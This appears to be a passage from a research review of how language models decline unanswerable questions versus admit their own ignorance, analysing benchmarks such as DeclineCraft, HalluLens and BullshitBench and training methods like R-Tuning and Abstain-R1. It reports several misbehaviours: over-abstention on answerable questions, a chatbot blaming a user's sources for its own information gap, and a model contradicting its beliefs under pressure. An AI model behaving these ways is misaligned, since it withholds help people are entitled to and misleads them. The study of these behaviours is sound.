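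When models had wiki pages to read, thinking still changed admissions of ignorance to denials more often than the reverse (315 times versus 133). But it also led some models, mostly from the Qwen3 family, to admit ignorance where they had previously attempted an answer, so the average rate of admitting ignorance fell by only 0.9 points, which could be chance.

Thakur and colleagues note that their prompt didn't say the game might contain items newer than the model's knowledge, and that they haven't tested whether saying so would reduce denials. It seems likely to help. *Minecraft* is so well documented that a model that has never come across copper horse armor has good reason to think the item didn't exist when the model was trained. It could justifiably have replied, "As far as I know, there was no copper horse armor when I was trained," but it would be wrong to assume that nothing has changed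 since then.

DeclineCraft also can't show whether a model correctly denies that invented items exist. Thakur and colleagues removed questions about invented items when they found them, so a denial is almost always wrong. A model that got better at spotting invented items might also deny more real items that are new, and its results on this test would only get worse.

Similar denials occur outside games. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus recounts that ChatGPT denied that the United States had captured Maduro, then attributed the "confusion" to "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation". The reply in effect blamed the user's sources for a gap in ChatGPT's own information.

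### Do models blame the question for their own limits?

The evidence shows that models sometimes blame the question for their own ignorance, but not that they usually do. DeclineCraft provides the best support because its models answered in their own words. Without documents, they denied the existence of real things in about a third of their replies. The figures of 94.6% to 100% come from a leading question that made models choose between two reasons, and UA-Bench's scores don't distinguish blaming the question from overconfidence.

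Models often seem to treat their failure to find an answer as a sign that there isn't one. GPT-5.4-nano found nothing that settled whether Jack was an iPhone and concluded that the question could not be settled. Qwen3 32B had no record of copper horse armor and concluded that it didn't exist. This inference is sound when the search would have found any answer that existed. Models go wrong when they rely on it after an incomplete search or with outdated information.

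If this is right, models should stop blaming the question once they have been shown that it has an answer. The results of *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) fit this prediction. Six models tried to match texts to the ages of their writers. After each attempt, the researchers revealed the correct answer and asked the model to explain its reasoning. The models blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of 603 sessions. The researchers identified blame by its wording and could have missed some cases, but such a low figure makes it unlikely that models blame the question simply to excuse their mistakes. This is only indirect support, because the task is very different from answering factual questions.

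A better test would pair new, real items with equally plausible invented ones and let models explain in their own words why they can't answer. Their explanations should differ between the real and invented items only if they have some information about which are real. When a model has no such information, as with the village of Lower Carrowby, it should say that the item may not exist or that it may exist without the model knowing about it.

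A model that can search doesn't have to decide in advance why it can't answer a question. Jung and Gonen observe that commercial chatbots with web search are better at declining questions about invented terms, probably because the search finds no matches. In DeclineCraft, giving models five passages from the old wiki pages raised the share of replies that admitted ignorance from 17.1% to 56.4% and reduced premise denials from 32.4% to 13.8%. The passages didn't contain the answers, but they may have made it clearer what information was missing.

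More searching didn't always help. When models could request up to two further rounds of passages, admissions of ignorance fell to 46.4%. For example, GPT-OSS 120B first admitted that it couldn't answer a question about the Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the pages were written. It then searched further, found a page on the Magma Cube, mistook the two for the same creature, and answered about the Magma Cube instead.

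## Whether models good at one are good at the other

To test whether models that handle unanswerable questions well also admit when they don't know an answer, researchers can give many models both kinds of question and see whether the results correlate. A positive correlation is easy to find, but it may show only that some models decline more often than others.

### How caution alone creates a correlation

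Suppose a model abstains when its doubt about a question passes a threshold. For questions whose answers it knows, its doubt is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For answerable questions whose answers it doesn't know, and for unanswerable questions, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is the same. The table shows how often the model would abstain at a high and a low threshold.

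| Threshold | Known answers | Answerable unknowns | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | 31% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 69% | 69% |

Lowering the abstention threshold more than doubles how often the model declines both unanswerable questions and questions whose answers it doesn't know. It doesn't make the model better at distinguishing these from questions it can answer, since the AUROC of its doubt score is 0.76 with either threshold. If ten models differed only in their thresholds, their abstention rates on the two kinds of questions would correlate perfectly.

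The correlation can be positive even when models that are better at declining one kind of question are worse at declining the other. For example, two cautious models could have a threshold of 0 and two bold ones a threshold of 2. In each pair, one model could have an average doubt of 1.5 for unknown answers and 0.5 for unanswerable questions, and the other model could have the reverse.

| Model | Known answers | Answerable unknowns | Unanswerable questions |
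|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, better at unknowns | 50% | 93% | 69% |
| Cautious, better at unanswerable questions | 50% | 69% | 93% |
| Bold, better at unknowns | 2% | 31% | 7% |
| Bold, better at unanswerable questions | 2% | 7% | 31% |

The last two columns have a correlation of 0.74, because the difference in caution is larger than the difference in ability.

One remedy is to compare how well models discriminate instead of how often they abstain. Psychologists use a measure called *d*′ for this:

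*d*′ = *z*(share of difficult questions declined) − *z*(share of known questions declined)

Here *z* converts a share into standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes 0.5, 31% becomes −0.5 and 7% becomes −1.5. In the first example, *d*′ is 1 with both the high threshold (−0.5 − (−1.5)) and the low one (0.5 − (−0.5)), so it correctly shows no change. In the second example, the correlation across the four models between *d*′ for unknowns and *d*′ for unanswerable questions is −1. The AUROC and the Refusal Index serve the same purpose as *d*′.

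Another remedy is to hold over-abstention constant with a partial correlation. If *u* is the abstention rate on unknowns, *n* the rate on unanswerable questions and *o* the rate of over-abstention, then

*r*(*u*, *n* given *o*) = [*r*(*u*, *n*) − *r*(*u*, *o*) *r*(*n*, *o*)] / √[(1 − *r*(*u*, *o*)²)(1 − *r*(*n*, *o*)²)]

For the four imaginary models, this also comes to −1.

Both remedies need questions that the models can answer, ideally a separate set for each kind of difficult question. If a researcher uses one set for both kinds, a model that happens to decline several questions in it will have a lower *d*′ for both, which alone would produce some positive correlation.

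A study would also need many models. With 18 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 before its 95% interval excludes zero, and a correlation of 0.3 would require about 43 models. These figures apply only if the models are independent, and versions of the same model are not.

UA-Bench and HalluLens each test the same models on both kinds of question, but neither reports a correlation between the two abilities that controls for over-abstention. Their published results allow rougher calculations.

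### The two scores in UA-Bench

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* reports four scores for each model, with separate scores for faulty questions and for the model's own limits on both knowledge and reasoning tasks. The table shows correlations calculated from these scores for all 18 models.

| Scores compared | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty questions and own limits, both on knowledge tasks | 0.60 | 0.19 to 0.83 |
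| Faulty questions and own limits, both on reasoning tasks | 0.29 | −0.20 to 0.67 |
| Faulty questions on knowledge tasks, own limits on reasoning tasks | 0.55 | 0.11 to 0.81 |
| Own limits on knowledge tasks, faulty questions on reasoning tasks | 0.43 | −0.05 to 0.75 |
| Faulty questions, knowledge and reasoning tasks | 0.81 | 0.55 to 0.93 |
| Own limits, knowledge and reasoning tasks | 0.61 | 0.21 to 0.84 |

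On knowledge tasks, models that were better at identifying faulty questions also tended to be better at recognizing their own limits. The correlation is still 0.59 after controlling for accuracy, so differences in how much the models know do not explain it. On reasoning tasks, the correlation was weaker and may not exist.

The scoring accounts for some of the link, because some errors lower both scores. Suppose a model labels 80% of unanswerable questions "Data Uncertain" and 10% "Model Uncertain". Among the answerable questions it fails on, it labels 60% "Model Uncertain" and 10% "Data Uncertain". It scores 84% for identifying unanswerable questions and 71% for identifying its own limits. If it instead labels 20% of those failed questions "Model Uncertain" and 50% "Data Uncertain", its scores fall to 70% and 31%, even though it labels the unanswerable questions as before.

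The third and fourth rows of the table avoid this overlap by comparing scores from different questions. Their correlations average 0.49, so the overlap probably doesn't fully explain the relationship. General caution still could, since a model that rarely uses either label will score badly on everything. Ren and colleagues report accuracy, but not how often models declined questions they could have answered, so we can't tell from their results whether higher-scoring models are better at recognizing which questions to decline or just decline more often.

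The last two rows are not enough to tell whether identifying faulty questions and recognizing one's limits are a single ability or two related ones. If they were a single ability, scores for one should correlate with scores for the other across tasks about as well as scores for the same one do. The average correlation is 0.71 for the same ability and 0.49 for different abilities, but this gap depends heavily on Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, which did badly on faulty questions in both kinds of task. Without its two versions, the averages are 0.58 and 0.49, too close to support any conclusion.

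The intervals are also too narrow, because the 18 results come from only five developers. Ten are from versions of Qwen3 and five are from OpenAI models. A training choice by Qwen's developers could affect all ten Qwen3 results.

A comparison within the Qwen3 family avoids some of these problems. On knowledge tasks, the thinking version of Qwen3-8B scored 32 points higher than the ordinary version on recognizing its limits and 9 points lower on faulty questions. The two scores also moved in opposite directions for the models with 1.7, 4 and 32 billion parameters, although some of the changes were under a point. Both scores fell only for the largest model.

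If both scores measured the same ability, they should usually rise or fall together. But a change in how often the models use each label could also explain the result. A model that starts using "Model Uncertain" for all kinds of difficult questions will gain on one score and lose on the other without getting any better at identifying its own limits. On reasoning tasks, the thinking version scored lower on both measures in four of the five pairs.

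### Real and invented subjects in HalluLens

*HalluLens* separates the two kinds of abstention better, because it tests them with different questions and doesn't ask models to choose between labels. The paper, from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested 13 models, mostly from 2024.

Bang and colleagues used a program to write 5,000 short questions about real subjects from Wikipedia pages, which ranged from prominent to obscure. One question asked who played flute on "Living in the Material World". They also invented subjects, recombining parts of real names to create animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and using language models to make up businesses, events and products. They then asked the tested models for information about each invented subject, such as a description of a printer from the "JetPrintIMIO" brand. A model failed if its reply treated the subject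 as real.

Bang and colleagues count every abstention on a real subject as a false refusal, because they assume the models were trained on Wikipedia and so should be able to answer. But models don't retain everything in their training data. Even GPT-4o, which answered the most questions correctly, got only 53% right. Many of the abstentions must therefore have been appropriate responses to answerable questions whose answers the model lacked.

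The table gives the results for six of the models. The second column comes from another part of the benchmark, which asked for at least a paragraph about better-known subjects.

| Model | Declined short questions | Declined paragraph requests | Wrong when it gave a short answer | Accepted invented subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 9% | 27% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 23% | 48% | 13% |
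| Qwen2.5 14B | 16% | 0.5% | 78% | 30% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64% | 9% | 51% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 0.1% | 45% | 42% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1% | 0% | 76% | 83% |

Across all 13 models, declining short questions about real subjects correlates with rejecting invented subjects at 0.70, with an interval of 0.25 to 0.90. Kendall's τ, which compares how two lists rank the same models, is 0.67 for real and invented subjects. This is higher than the 0.59 that Bang and colleagues found between the two sets of invented subjects.

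Much of this probably reflects how readily each model declines questions in general. Llama 3.1 8B was the second best of the 13 models at rejecting invented subjects, but it also declined 83% of the short questions about real subjects. Mistral Nemo almost never declined anything.

Refusals of the paragraph requests can be used to adjust for caution. These requests concern better-known subjects, so a model that declines them is more likely to be declining something it could have answered. When the refusal rate on these requests is held constant, the correlation between the two abilities falls from 0.70 to 0.37, with an interval of −0.26 to 0.78. When models' ranks are used instead of their percentages, it falls from 0.82 to under 0.1. The link between the two abilities could therefore be entirely due to caution.

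These results do not rule out a link between the two abilities. Models' refusals on the paragraph requests correlate at 0.91 with their refusals on short questions, so controlling for one leaves very little variation in the other to study. The models may also have lacked the knowledge to answer some of the paragraph requests, in which case declining was not a mistake. Thirteen models, four of them versions of Llama 3, are too few to settle whether the abilities are linked.

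Another comparison uses the share of wrong answers among the short questions a model answered. This share should be low for a model that is good at declining what it doesn't know, although knowing more also lowers it. It correlates at 0.68 with accepting invented subjects. Holding the rate of declining short questions constant reduces the correlation to 0.43, with an interval of −0.19 to 0.81, which is weak evidence that something other than caution connects the two.

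Some pairs of models go against the general pattern. Claude 3 Haiku declined short questions four times as often as Qwen2.5 14B and was wrong much less often when it answered, yet it accepted more invented subjects. The whole difference came from invented animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, where Haiku accepted 69% and Qwen 48%. For invented businesses, events and products, Haiku accepted 10% and Qwen 11%.

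Grading accounts for some of these differences. Claude models often gave a sentence or two about an invented plant and then warned that this was all they could confidently provide, which still counted as accepting the plant. The Gemma models refused to discuss any medicine, real or not, so they got credit for rejecting the invented ones.

*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) used the same tasks to compare models that share much of their knowledge. Dream-7B started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, and its developers then trained it to write by diffusion, which fills in a whole passage over many steps instead of writing one token after another. Dream declined more of the real questions than Qwen (27% against 18%) but also accepted slightly more of the invented subjects (98.5% against 94%). If Dream were simply more cautious than Qwen, it would have accepted fewer of them.

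The second pair that Guo and Tan tested fits the caution explanation better. LLaDA-8B, another diffusion model, declined fewer real questions than Llama 3 8B (21% against 29%) and accepted more invented subjects (87% against 73%). All four models were base models and accepted most of the invented subjects. The diffusion models sometimes produced broken or irrelevant text, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

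### Nonsense questions in BullshitBench

Models differ far more on BullshitBench, a test by Peter Gostev. Arena, a company known for ranking AI models, presents it on its website. The 100 questions in the second version cover software, finance, law, medicine and physics, and use real technical terms in ways that make no sense. A similar question, not taken from the test, would be how much weight a company's refund policy can bear.

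Three language models grade each response on whether it clearly rejects the question, notices a problem but goes along with the premise, or treats the question as valid. In the spring 2026 results, which cover 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the share of clear rejections ranged from 2% to 91%.

| Model | Clear rejections |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent version | 67% |
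| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 12% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% |

Claude models took the top 11 places and also had the highest scores on the Refusal Index. Since that index mostly removes the effect of caution, this is some of the better evidence that the two abilities go together. But this compares developers, the two tests used different models, and one company could have succeeded at both by working on each separately.

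GPT-4o did well on both kinds of question in one benchmark but poorly in others. In UA-Bench, it had the best score of all 18 models for identifying faulty questions on knowledge tasks, and the second best for recognizing its own limits. In BullshitBench, it clearly rejected only 12% of the questions. In HalluLens, it declined just 4% of the questions about real subjects, although almost half of its answers were wrong. The most likely reason is that UA-Bench's prompt offers a label for each problem. GPT-4o could use the labels when told to but seldom expressed doubt unprompted. A benchmark's prompt can therefore affect the results as much as the kind of question does.

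Results also vary among tests of faulty questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly rejected only 20% of the questions in BullshitBench, but it did much better on Jung and Gonen's invented technical terms. An unfamiliar term is itself a warning, but BullshitBench uses familiar terms, so a model has to notice that they don't fit together. Gemini 3 recognized more false premises than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the small test by Pan, Zhao and colleagues, but Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on BullshitBench, at 74% to 79% depending on the setting. If tests of faulty questions disagree this much, a weak correlation between one of them and a test of factual knowledge would be little evidence about the underlying abilities.

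BullshitBench's scoring may also reward a particular style of reply, because a model has to decline to engage with the question to get full credit. A reply to the refund question might point out that policies don't bear weight, guess that the user is asking how many refunds the company can afford, and answer that instead. Many users would prefer this to a bare rejection, but a grader could class it as only partial recognition. A model trained to be blunt would then score higher than one that was just as good at spotting nonsense but more accommodating. The three graders agree about 80% of the time, so there could be many doubtful cases. One of the graders, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also the top-ranked model.

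All 100 questions are nonsense, so the test can't show how much of Claude's lead comes from telling nonsense from sense and how much from a readiness to object. The lead is large enough that this readiness probably doesn't explain all of it, but separating the two would require a matching set of sensible questions with equally odd wording.

Arena also found that longer reasoning did not reliably help models reject nonsense and made several model families worse at it. In DeclineCraft, however, thinking made models deny premises more often, and the things they said did not exist were real. Reasoning evidently does not make models consistently more or less likely to deny a premise.

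### Claude models from 2026

Comparing successive models from one developer is useful because the company usually keeps the questions and grading the same. Anthropic listed factual questions and false premises as separate tests in an earlier system card, the report it publishes with a new model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every honesty measure, including tests of factual hallucination and resistance to false premises. A model can therefore improve in many aspects of honesty at once, though not necessarily in all of them.

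The later cards for Claude Opus 5 and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 list no separate test of false premises. They report results on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics that models answer from memory. The net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. A model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, so a higher net score may reflect more knowledge rather than better judgment about when to abstain.

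Anthropic reports a net score of 0.49 for Opus 5, which came out in July 2026. Its accuracy was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's, and its rate of wrong answers was 6% higher. If these are percentage points, its abstentions fell by 17 points and its net score rose by 5. In wider tests, Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

Opus 5 did much better on two tests that involve faulty material from a user. In one, Anthropic gave it a dataset and existing analysis code. Either the data had a flaw, such as missing values, or the code handled the data wrongly. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 all noticed the problem every time. In the other test, a teammate gave Opus 5 a command that would not have worked, for a tool it had not seen in training, and asked for something similar. Opus 5 was more reliable than any earlier Claude model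 at checking the documentation before running anything, and its score was close to the maximum.

So Opus 5 was better than its predecessor at checking a faulty command but gave more wrong answers from memory. Neither test is a proper substitute for false-premise questions, though. The model could inspect the data and read the documentation in the command test, but it had nothing to consult on AA-Omniscience. The command test also measures how a model handles its own ignorance, since Opus 5 had never seen the tool. A better interpretation may be that Opus 5 is more careful when it can check than when it can't.

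The results for Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, are also mixed. It gives more wrong answers from memory than Mythos 5, but Anthropic found that in simulated conversations it was much less likely than earlier models to misstate what was in a file or what a user had said. These misstatements are another kind of hallucination, in which the correct information is available to the model.

Mythos 5.1 also did worse on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. When instructed, it was more likely than recent Claude models to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Its reasoning described the claims as false but the request as harmless. Similarly, a model might recognize a false premise and go along with it to be agreeable.

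Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best model at rejecting nonsense on BullshitBench, but it still had considerable room to improve on hallucination, since Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less. The two results come from different tests, and the improvement doesn't show how Sonnet 4.6 compared with other companies' models on hallucination. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Testing all these models on both AA-Omniscience and a set of false-premise questions mixed with sound ones would be more informative than any of the comparisons above.

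## Whether training one ability improves the other

The two abilities can correlate across models because some developers train their models more carefully than others or make them more cautious. Researchers can avoid this problem by training one model to decline one kind of question and comparing it with the original version on the other kind. Both versions start with the same knowledge, so any change in the second ability comes from the training.

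However, a model trained on thousands of "I don't know" responses may just give that response more often to all questions, like the hypothetical model whose threshold fell. To calculate *d*′ and rule this out, a study must also measure how often the trained model abstains on questions it could answer.

### From unknown answers to unanswerable questions

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a model each training question once and compared its answer with the correct one. If the two matched, they wrote "I am sure" after the correct answer, and if not, "I am unsure". They then fine-tuned the model on these examples. All the questions, such as which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of, had answers.

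Zhang and colleagues then tested the trained models on FalseQA, the unanswerable part of SelfAware, and NEC, a set of questions about invented things, such as the lifespan of an animal called Leogoteo. Trained models with 3 to 13 billion parameters declined 87% to 99% of these questions. The untrained models declined 2% to 28%, and models fine-tuned on the correct answers alone declined 1% to 35%, although their prompts included the option to decline. Zhang and colleagues concluded that declining is a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks.

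These figures all measure abstention recall, because the study left out the sound questions in FalseQA and SelfAware. The study therefore can't show whether the models could tell unanswerable questions from sound ones.

A variant of the method replaces the answer to each question the model got wrong with an admission of ignorance. After this training, LLaMA 7B declined about 98% or more of the questions in each unanswerable set, but it answered only 28% of factual questions from subject areas outside its training. The reported figures imply that it declined 84% of the factual questions that the original model got wrong and 49% of those that the original model got right. The training taught the model something about which answers it lacked, but it also made the model so willing to decline that its high scores on unanswerable questions are little evidence that it recognizes them.

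The variant's admissions of ignorance also came from the 16 sentences that SelfAware uses to detect uncertainty, many of which describe the state of human knowledge. This training teaches a model to describe its own ignorance as if nobody knew the answer. For example, when asked where Hippolyte Le Bas died, a trained model replied that it was impossible to know, although he died in Paris.

Cheng and colleagues measured more directly how often training a model to decline unknown questions makes it decline known ones too. After fine-tuning on their Idk dataset, Llama 2 7B Chat declined 84% of the TriviaQA questions labeled unknown and 43% of those labeled known. On ALCUNA, a set of questions about invented entities, it declined 98%, compared with 92% for the original model with a prompt to admit ignorance. But the share of TriviaQA test questions it answered correctly fell from 37% to 29%,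 so a greater willingness to decline in general could explain the gain on ALCUNA.

Direct preference optimization, a form of preference training, gave better evidence. The model learned to prefer a correct answer over "I don't know" when it knew the answer, and "I don't know" over a wrong answer when it didn't. Compared with the prompt alone, this training raised correct answers from 37.4% to 39.3% of test questions and justified admissions of ignorance from 29.6% to 38.6%. The model again declined 98% of the ALCUNA questions. Caution alone is unlikely to explain these results, because the model also gave more correct answers.

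However, this training is most likely to help with unanswerable questions about invented entities. A model that learns to decline when it doesn't recognize a name will decline questions about both obscure real villages and invented ones. The training is less likely to help with the lightbulb question, which contains no unfamiliar name.

It is also unclear how much such training teaches a model about its own knowledge. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 on labels made from the errors of two other models, Mistral and Baichuan. Those labels marked more questions as unknown than Llama 2's own did, and Llama 2 became more cautious, declining 61% of the questions it knew after training on Mistral's labels and 81% after training on Baichuan's. But its *d*′ for separating unknown from known questions was 1.13 with Mistral's labels and 0.95 with Baichuan's, not far below the 1.18 with its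 own. Much of what it learned may therefore have been which questions are hard for language models in general.

### GeoDe and familiar topics

GeoDe, a method that An and colleagues published in April 2026, tries to remove unreliable labels before training. They used 10,000 TriviaQA questions to train a probe that predicts from a model's hidden state whether it will answer correctly. The probe draws a boundary between known and unknown questions, and a question's distance from the boundary is

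distance = |**w** · **x** + *b*| / ‖**w**‖

where **x** is the hidden state, **w** holds the probe's weights and *b* is a constant. For the questions nearest the boundary, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, little better than guessing. An and colleagues therefore took the rest of the TriviaQA training questions and kept only the quarter farthest from the boundary. They fine-tuned the model to answer those on the known side and say "I don't know" to the others.

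The table gives abstention rates on three sets of unanswerable questions. The GeoDe figures are for the version that reads the hidden state before the model begins to answer.

| Model and method | ALCUNA | FalseQA | SelfAware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompt only | 85.9% | 62.4% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Tuning | 78.2% | 67.5% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, GeoDe | 94.5% | 67.6% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, prompt only | 78.4% | 49.8% | 50.9% |
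| Llama 3 8B, R-Tuning | 98.3% | 91.8% | 98.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, GeoDe | 98.2% | 92.4% | 99.2% |

With Qwen3-8B, GeoDe did far better than R-Tuning on ALCUNA's invented entities, where R-Tuning did worse than the prompt alone. On FalseQA's false premises, the two methods scored about the same, only about 5 points above the prompt alone. An and colleagues suggest that familiar things give a model an illusion of knowledge, which is plausible and fits the difference between the two kinds of question. One FalseQA question is why mice can catch cats. Training data covers both animals well, so the model has to check the premise because a sign of missing knowledge won't help.

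Llama 3 8B is an apparent counterexample. Its abstention on the false-premise questions in FalseQA rose from 50% to over 90%, a larger gain than Qwen's, but its performance on ordinary questions also fell more. On Natural Questions, a set of Google queries not used in training, Llama's F1 on questions it had originally known fell from 61 to 47 with R-Tuning and to 54 with GeoDe. Qwen's fell from 55 to 50 with R-Tuning and to 54 with GeoDe. This is what one would expect if the training had mainly made Llama more willing to decline.

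An and colleagues also showed that the makeup of the training data affects this willingness. When they increased the share of "I don't know" examples in a training set of 20,000 questions, the trained model gave fewer wrong answers and fewer correct ones. They did not test sound questions alongside the three unanswerable sets, so it is unclear whether GeoDe made either model better at recognizing false premises.

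Reinforcement learning can make abstention much more selective, at least on mathematics problems that have answers. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, gave a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, *c* for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, with *c* between 0 and 1. Under this reward, a model gains by answering only if its chance of being right is above *c*. In practice, standard training methods often produced a model that always declined, because it then had almost no successes to learn from. Arora and colleagues instead maximized

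(1 − *c*) log *p*(correct) + *c* log(1 − *p*(wrong))

The first term falls without limit as correct answers become rarer, so the model has a strong incentive to keep trying. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered correct answers by only 3.1 percentage points. The model learned this without labels for which problems were too hard. Because wrong answers fell so much more than correct ones, the model must have become better at distinguishing problems it could solve from those it couldn't. This doesn't show that it would also detect a missing premise.

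### From unanswerable questions to unknown answers

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to make models decline less often. Shi and colleagues found that it lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention on unanswerable mathematics problems from 30% to 8%. Kirichenko and colleagues' findings for reasoning models are consistent with this. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on questions about time partly carried over to abstention on other topics, but reinforcement learning made the models overconfident.

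As a remedy, Shi and colleagues added unanswerable problems to the training. They had OpenAI's o3-mini make competition problems unanswerable by rewriting them. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting from 1, and erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The rewritten version leaves out the starting number, so it no longer has a single answer. In a manual check, about 87% of the rewrites were good.

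The model earned a reward of 1 for solving a sound problem or for replying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else. Admitting ignorance on a sound but difficult problem therefore earned no more than a wrong answer did. Suppose a model gives a probability *u* to a problem being unanswerable, and would solve it with probability *s* if it were sound. Its average rewards are

declining: *u*

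answering: (1 − *u*) × *s*

If the model is certain that the problem is sound, *u* is 0 and guessing is never worse than declining. If *u* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.05, declining earns 0.1 and answering earns 0.045. So this training can teach a model to decline when it is stuck, but only if it suspects that the problem is faulty. A model that could perfectly recognize sound problems would learn to guess at every one it couldn't solve.

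When a tenth of the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 81% of the problems in UMWP, AbstentionBench's set of unanswerable word problems, compared with 1% after ordinary training. Its accuracy on five sets of answerable problems was 0 to 8 points lower. For example, it solved 23% of olympiad problems instead of 25%. The roughly three quarters that it failed to solve are answerable unknowns, but Shi and colleagues don't report how many it declined and how many it got wrong. They also didn't test answerable factual questions. It is therefore still unclear whether the training helped the model decline answerable questions that it couldn't answer correctly.

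One of their results suggests that willingness to decline explains part of the improvement on SelfAware. The training was meant to teach models to recognize faulty mathematics problems, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B hardly learned to do this, declining only 4% of one set of unanswerable problems and 1% of another. It still declined 35% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, compared with 16% after ordinary training, so better recognition of faulty mathematics problems can't explain the increase.

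Liang and colleagues reported much more about answerable questions for Abstain-R1, their April 2026 model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on 4,600 worked examples and then used reinforcement learning on Shi and colleagues' problems, with about 30% unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, the model received 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly explained what was missing. On an answerable problem, it received 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for declining. This reward discourages a model from admitting ignorance even more than Shi and colleagues' reward does, because declining an answerable problem scores lower than guessing wrongly.

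The table shows results on Liang and colleagues' own test, with *d*′ calculated from the two abstention rates.

| Version of the 3B model | Unanswerable: declined | Answerable: declined | Answerable: correct | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% | −0.4 |
| Original, with five worked examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 50.4% | 1.0 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% | 0.9 |
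| Trained with no penalty for declining answerable questions | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% | 1.3 |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% | 1.3 |

Abstain-R1 clearly became better at recognizing unanswerable questions. Its abstention rate on them rose by 59 points, while its rate on answerable questions rose by less than 2. It also correctly explained what was wrong with 55% of the unanswerable questions, up from under 1%. The penalty for declining answerable questions seems to have affected only the model's willingness to decline. The version trained without the penalty declined more questions of both kinds but had the same *d*′.

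Much of the improvement did not require training. Five worked examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised *d*′ from −0.4 to 1.0. The test also uses the same datasets as the fine-tuning examples. On Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice test not used in training, *d*′ rose only from 0.5 to 0.7.

Liang and colleagues do not separately score answerable questions whose answers the model doesn't know, but two rows of the table allow a rough estimate. The version trained without unanswerable questions almost never declined an answerable one, and got 67.5% right and 32% wrong. Abstain-R1, which was trained with them, got 57.2% right, declined 20.4% and got 22.4% wrong. Including unanswerable questions in training therefore reduced the number of correct answers by about 15% and the number of wrong answers by about 30%. Declining answerable questions at random would have reduced both by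 about 20%.

This suggests that learning to decline unanswerable questions made the model slightly better at declining questions it would have got wrong. But the evidence is weak. The two versions may also differ in how well they learned to solve problems, which would itself change the number of correct answers. And many of the answerable questions supply the facts they require, so a wrong answer often comes from bad reasoning rather than missing knowledge.

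### Training both abilities at once

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* reports another training experiment that used only mathematics problems. Of the 5,000 problems, 2,852 were ordinary, 554 were missing information and 1,594 were sound but rewritten to be extremely difficult without a computer. Because the training covered both abilities, the experiment shows whether they carry over from mathematics to factual questions, not whether training one improves the other. The model scored 1 for a correct answer or for choosing correctly between "Data Uncertain" and "Model Uncertain", 0 for replying "Model Uncertain" to an ordinary problem, and −1 for any other mistake.

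The table gives the scores for recognizing faulty questions (DU-F1) and the model's own limits (MU-F1), in percent.

| Model | Knowledge: DU-F1 | Knowledge: MU-F1 | Reasoning: DU-F1 | Reasoning: MU-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 67.6 | 7.6 | 68.6 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on answerable problems only | 69.6 | 1.7 | 21.4 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on all three types | 69.0 | 20.7 | 68.5 | 53.5 |
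| Qwen3-8B thinking, before training | 60.8 | 35.6 | 47.4 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-8B thinking, trained on all three types | 71.2 | 54.1 | 66.2 | 60.8 |

On the reasoning tasks, the gains did not come from declining problems that the models could solve, because accuracy rose slightly, from 72.3% to 73.4% for the smaller model and from 77.7% to 77.9% for the larger one. On the knowledge tasks, accuracy was between 5% and 7% before and after. The models could answer so few of these questions that accuracy is almost no help in detecting over-abstention, so it remains unclear whether their discrimination improved.

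The model may also have learned what the rewritten problems look like. It earned the full reward for labeling an extremely difficult problem "Model Uncertain" whether or not it could have solved it. Recognizing the rewritten problems can't easily explain the gains on factual questions, which look nothing like the training problems, although the model may just have learned to answer "Model Uncertain" more often.

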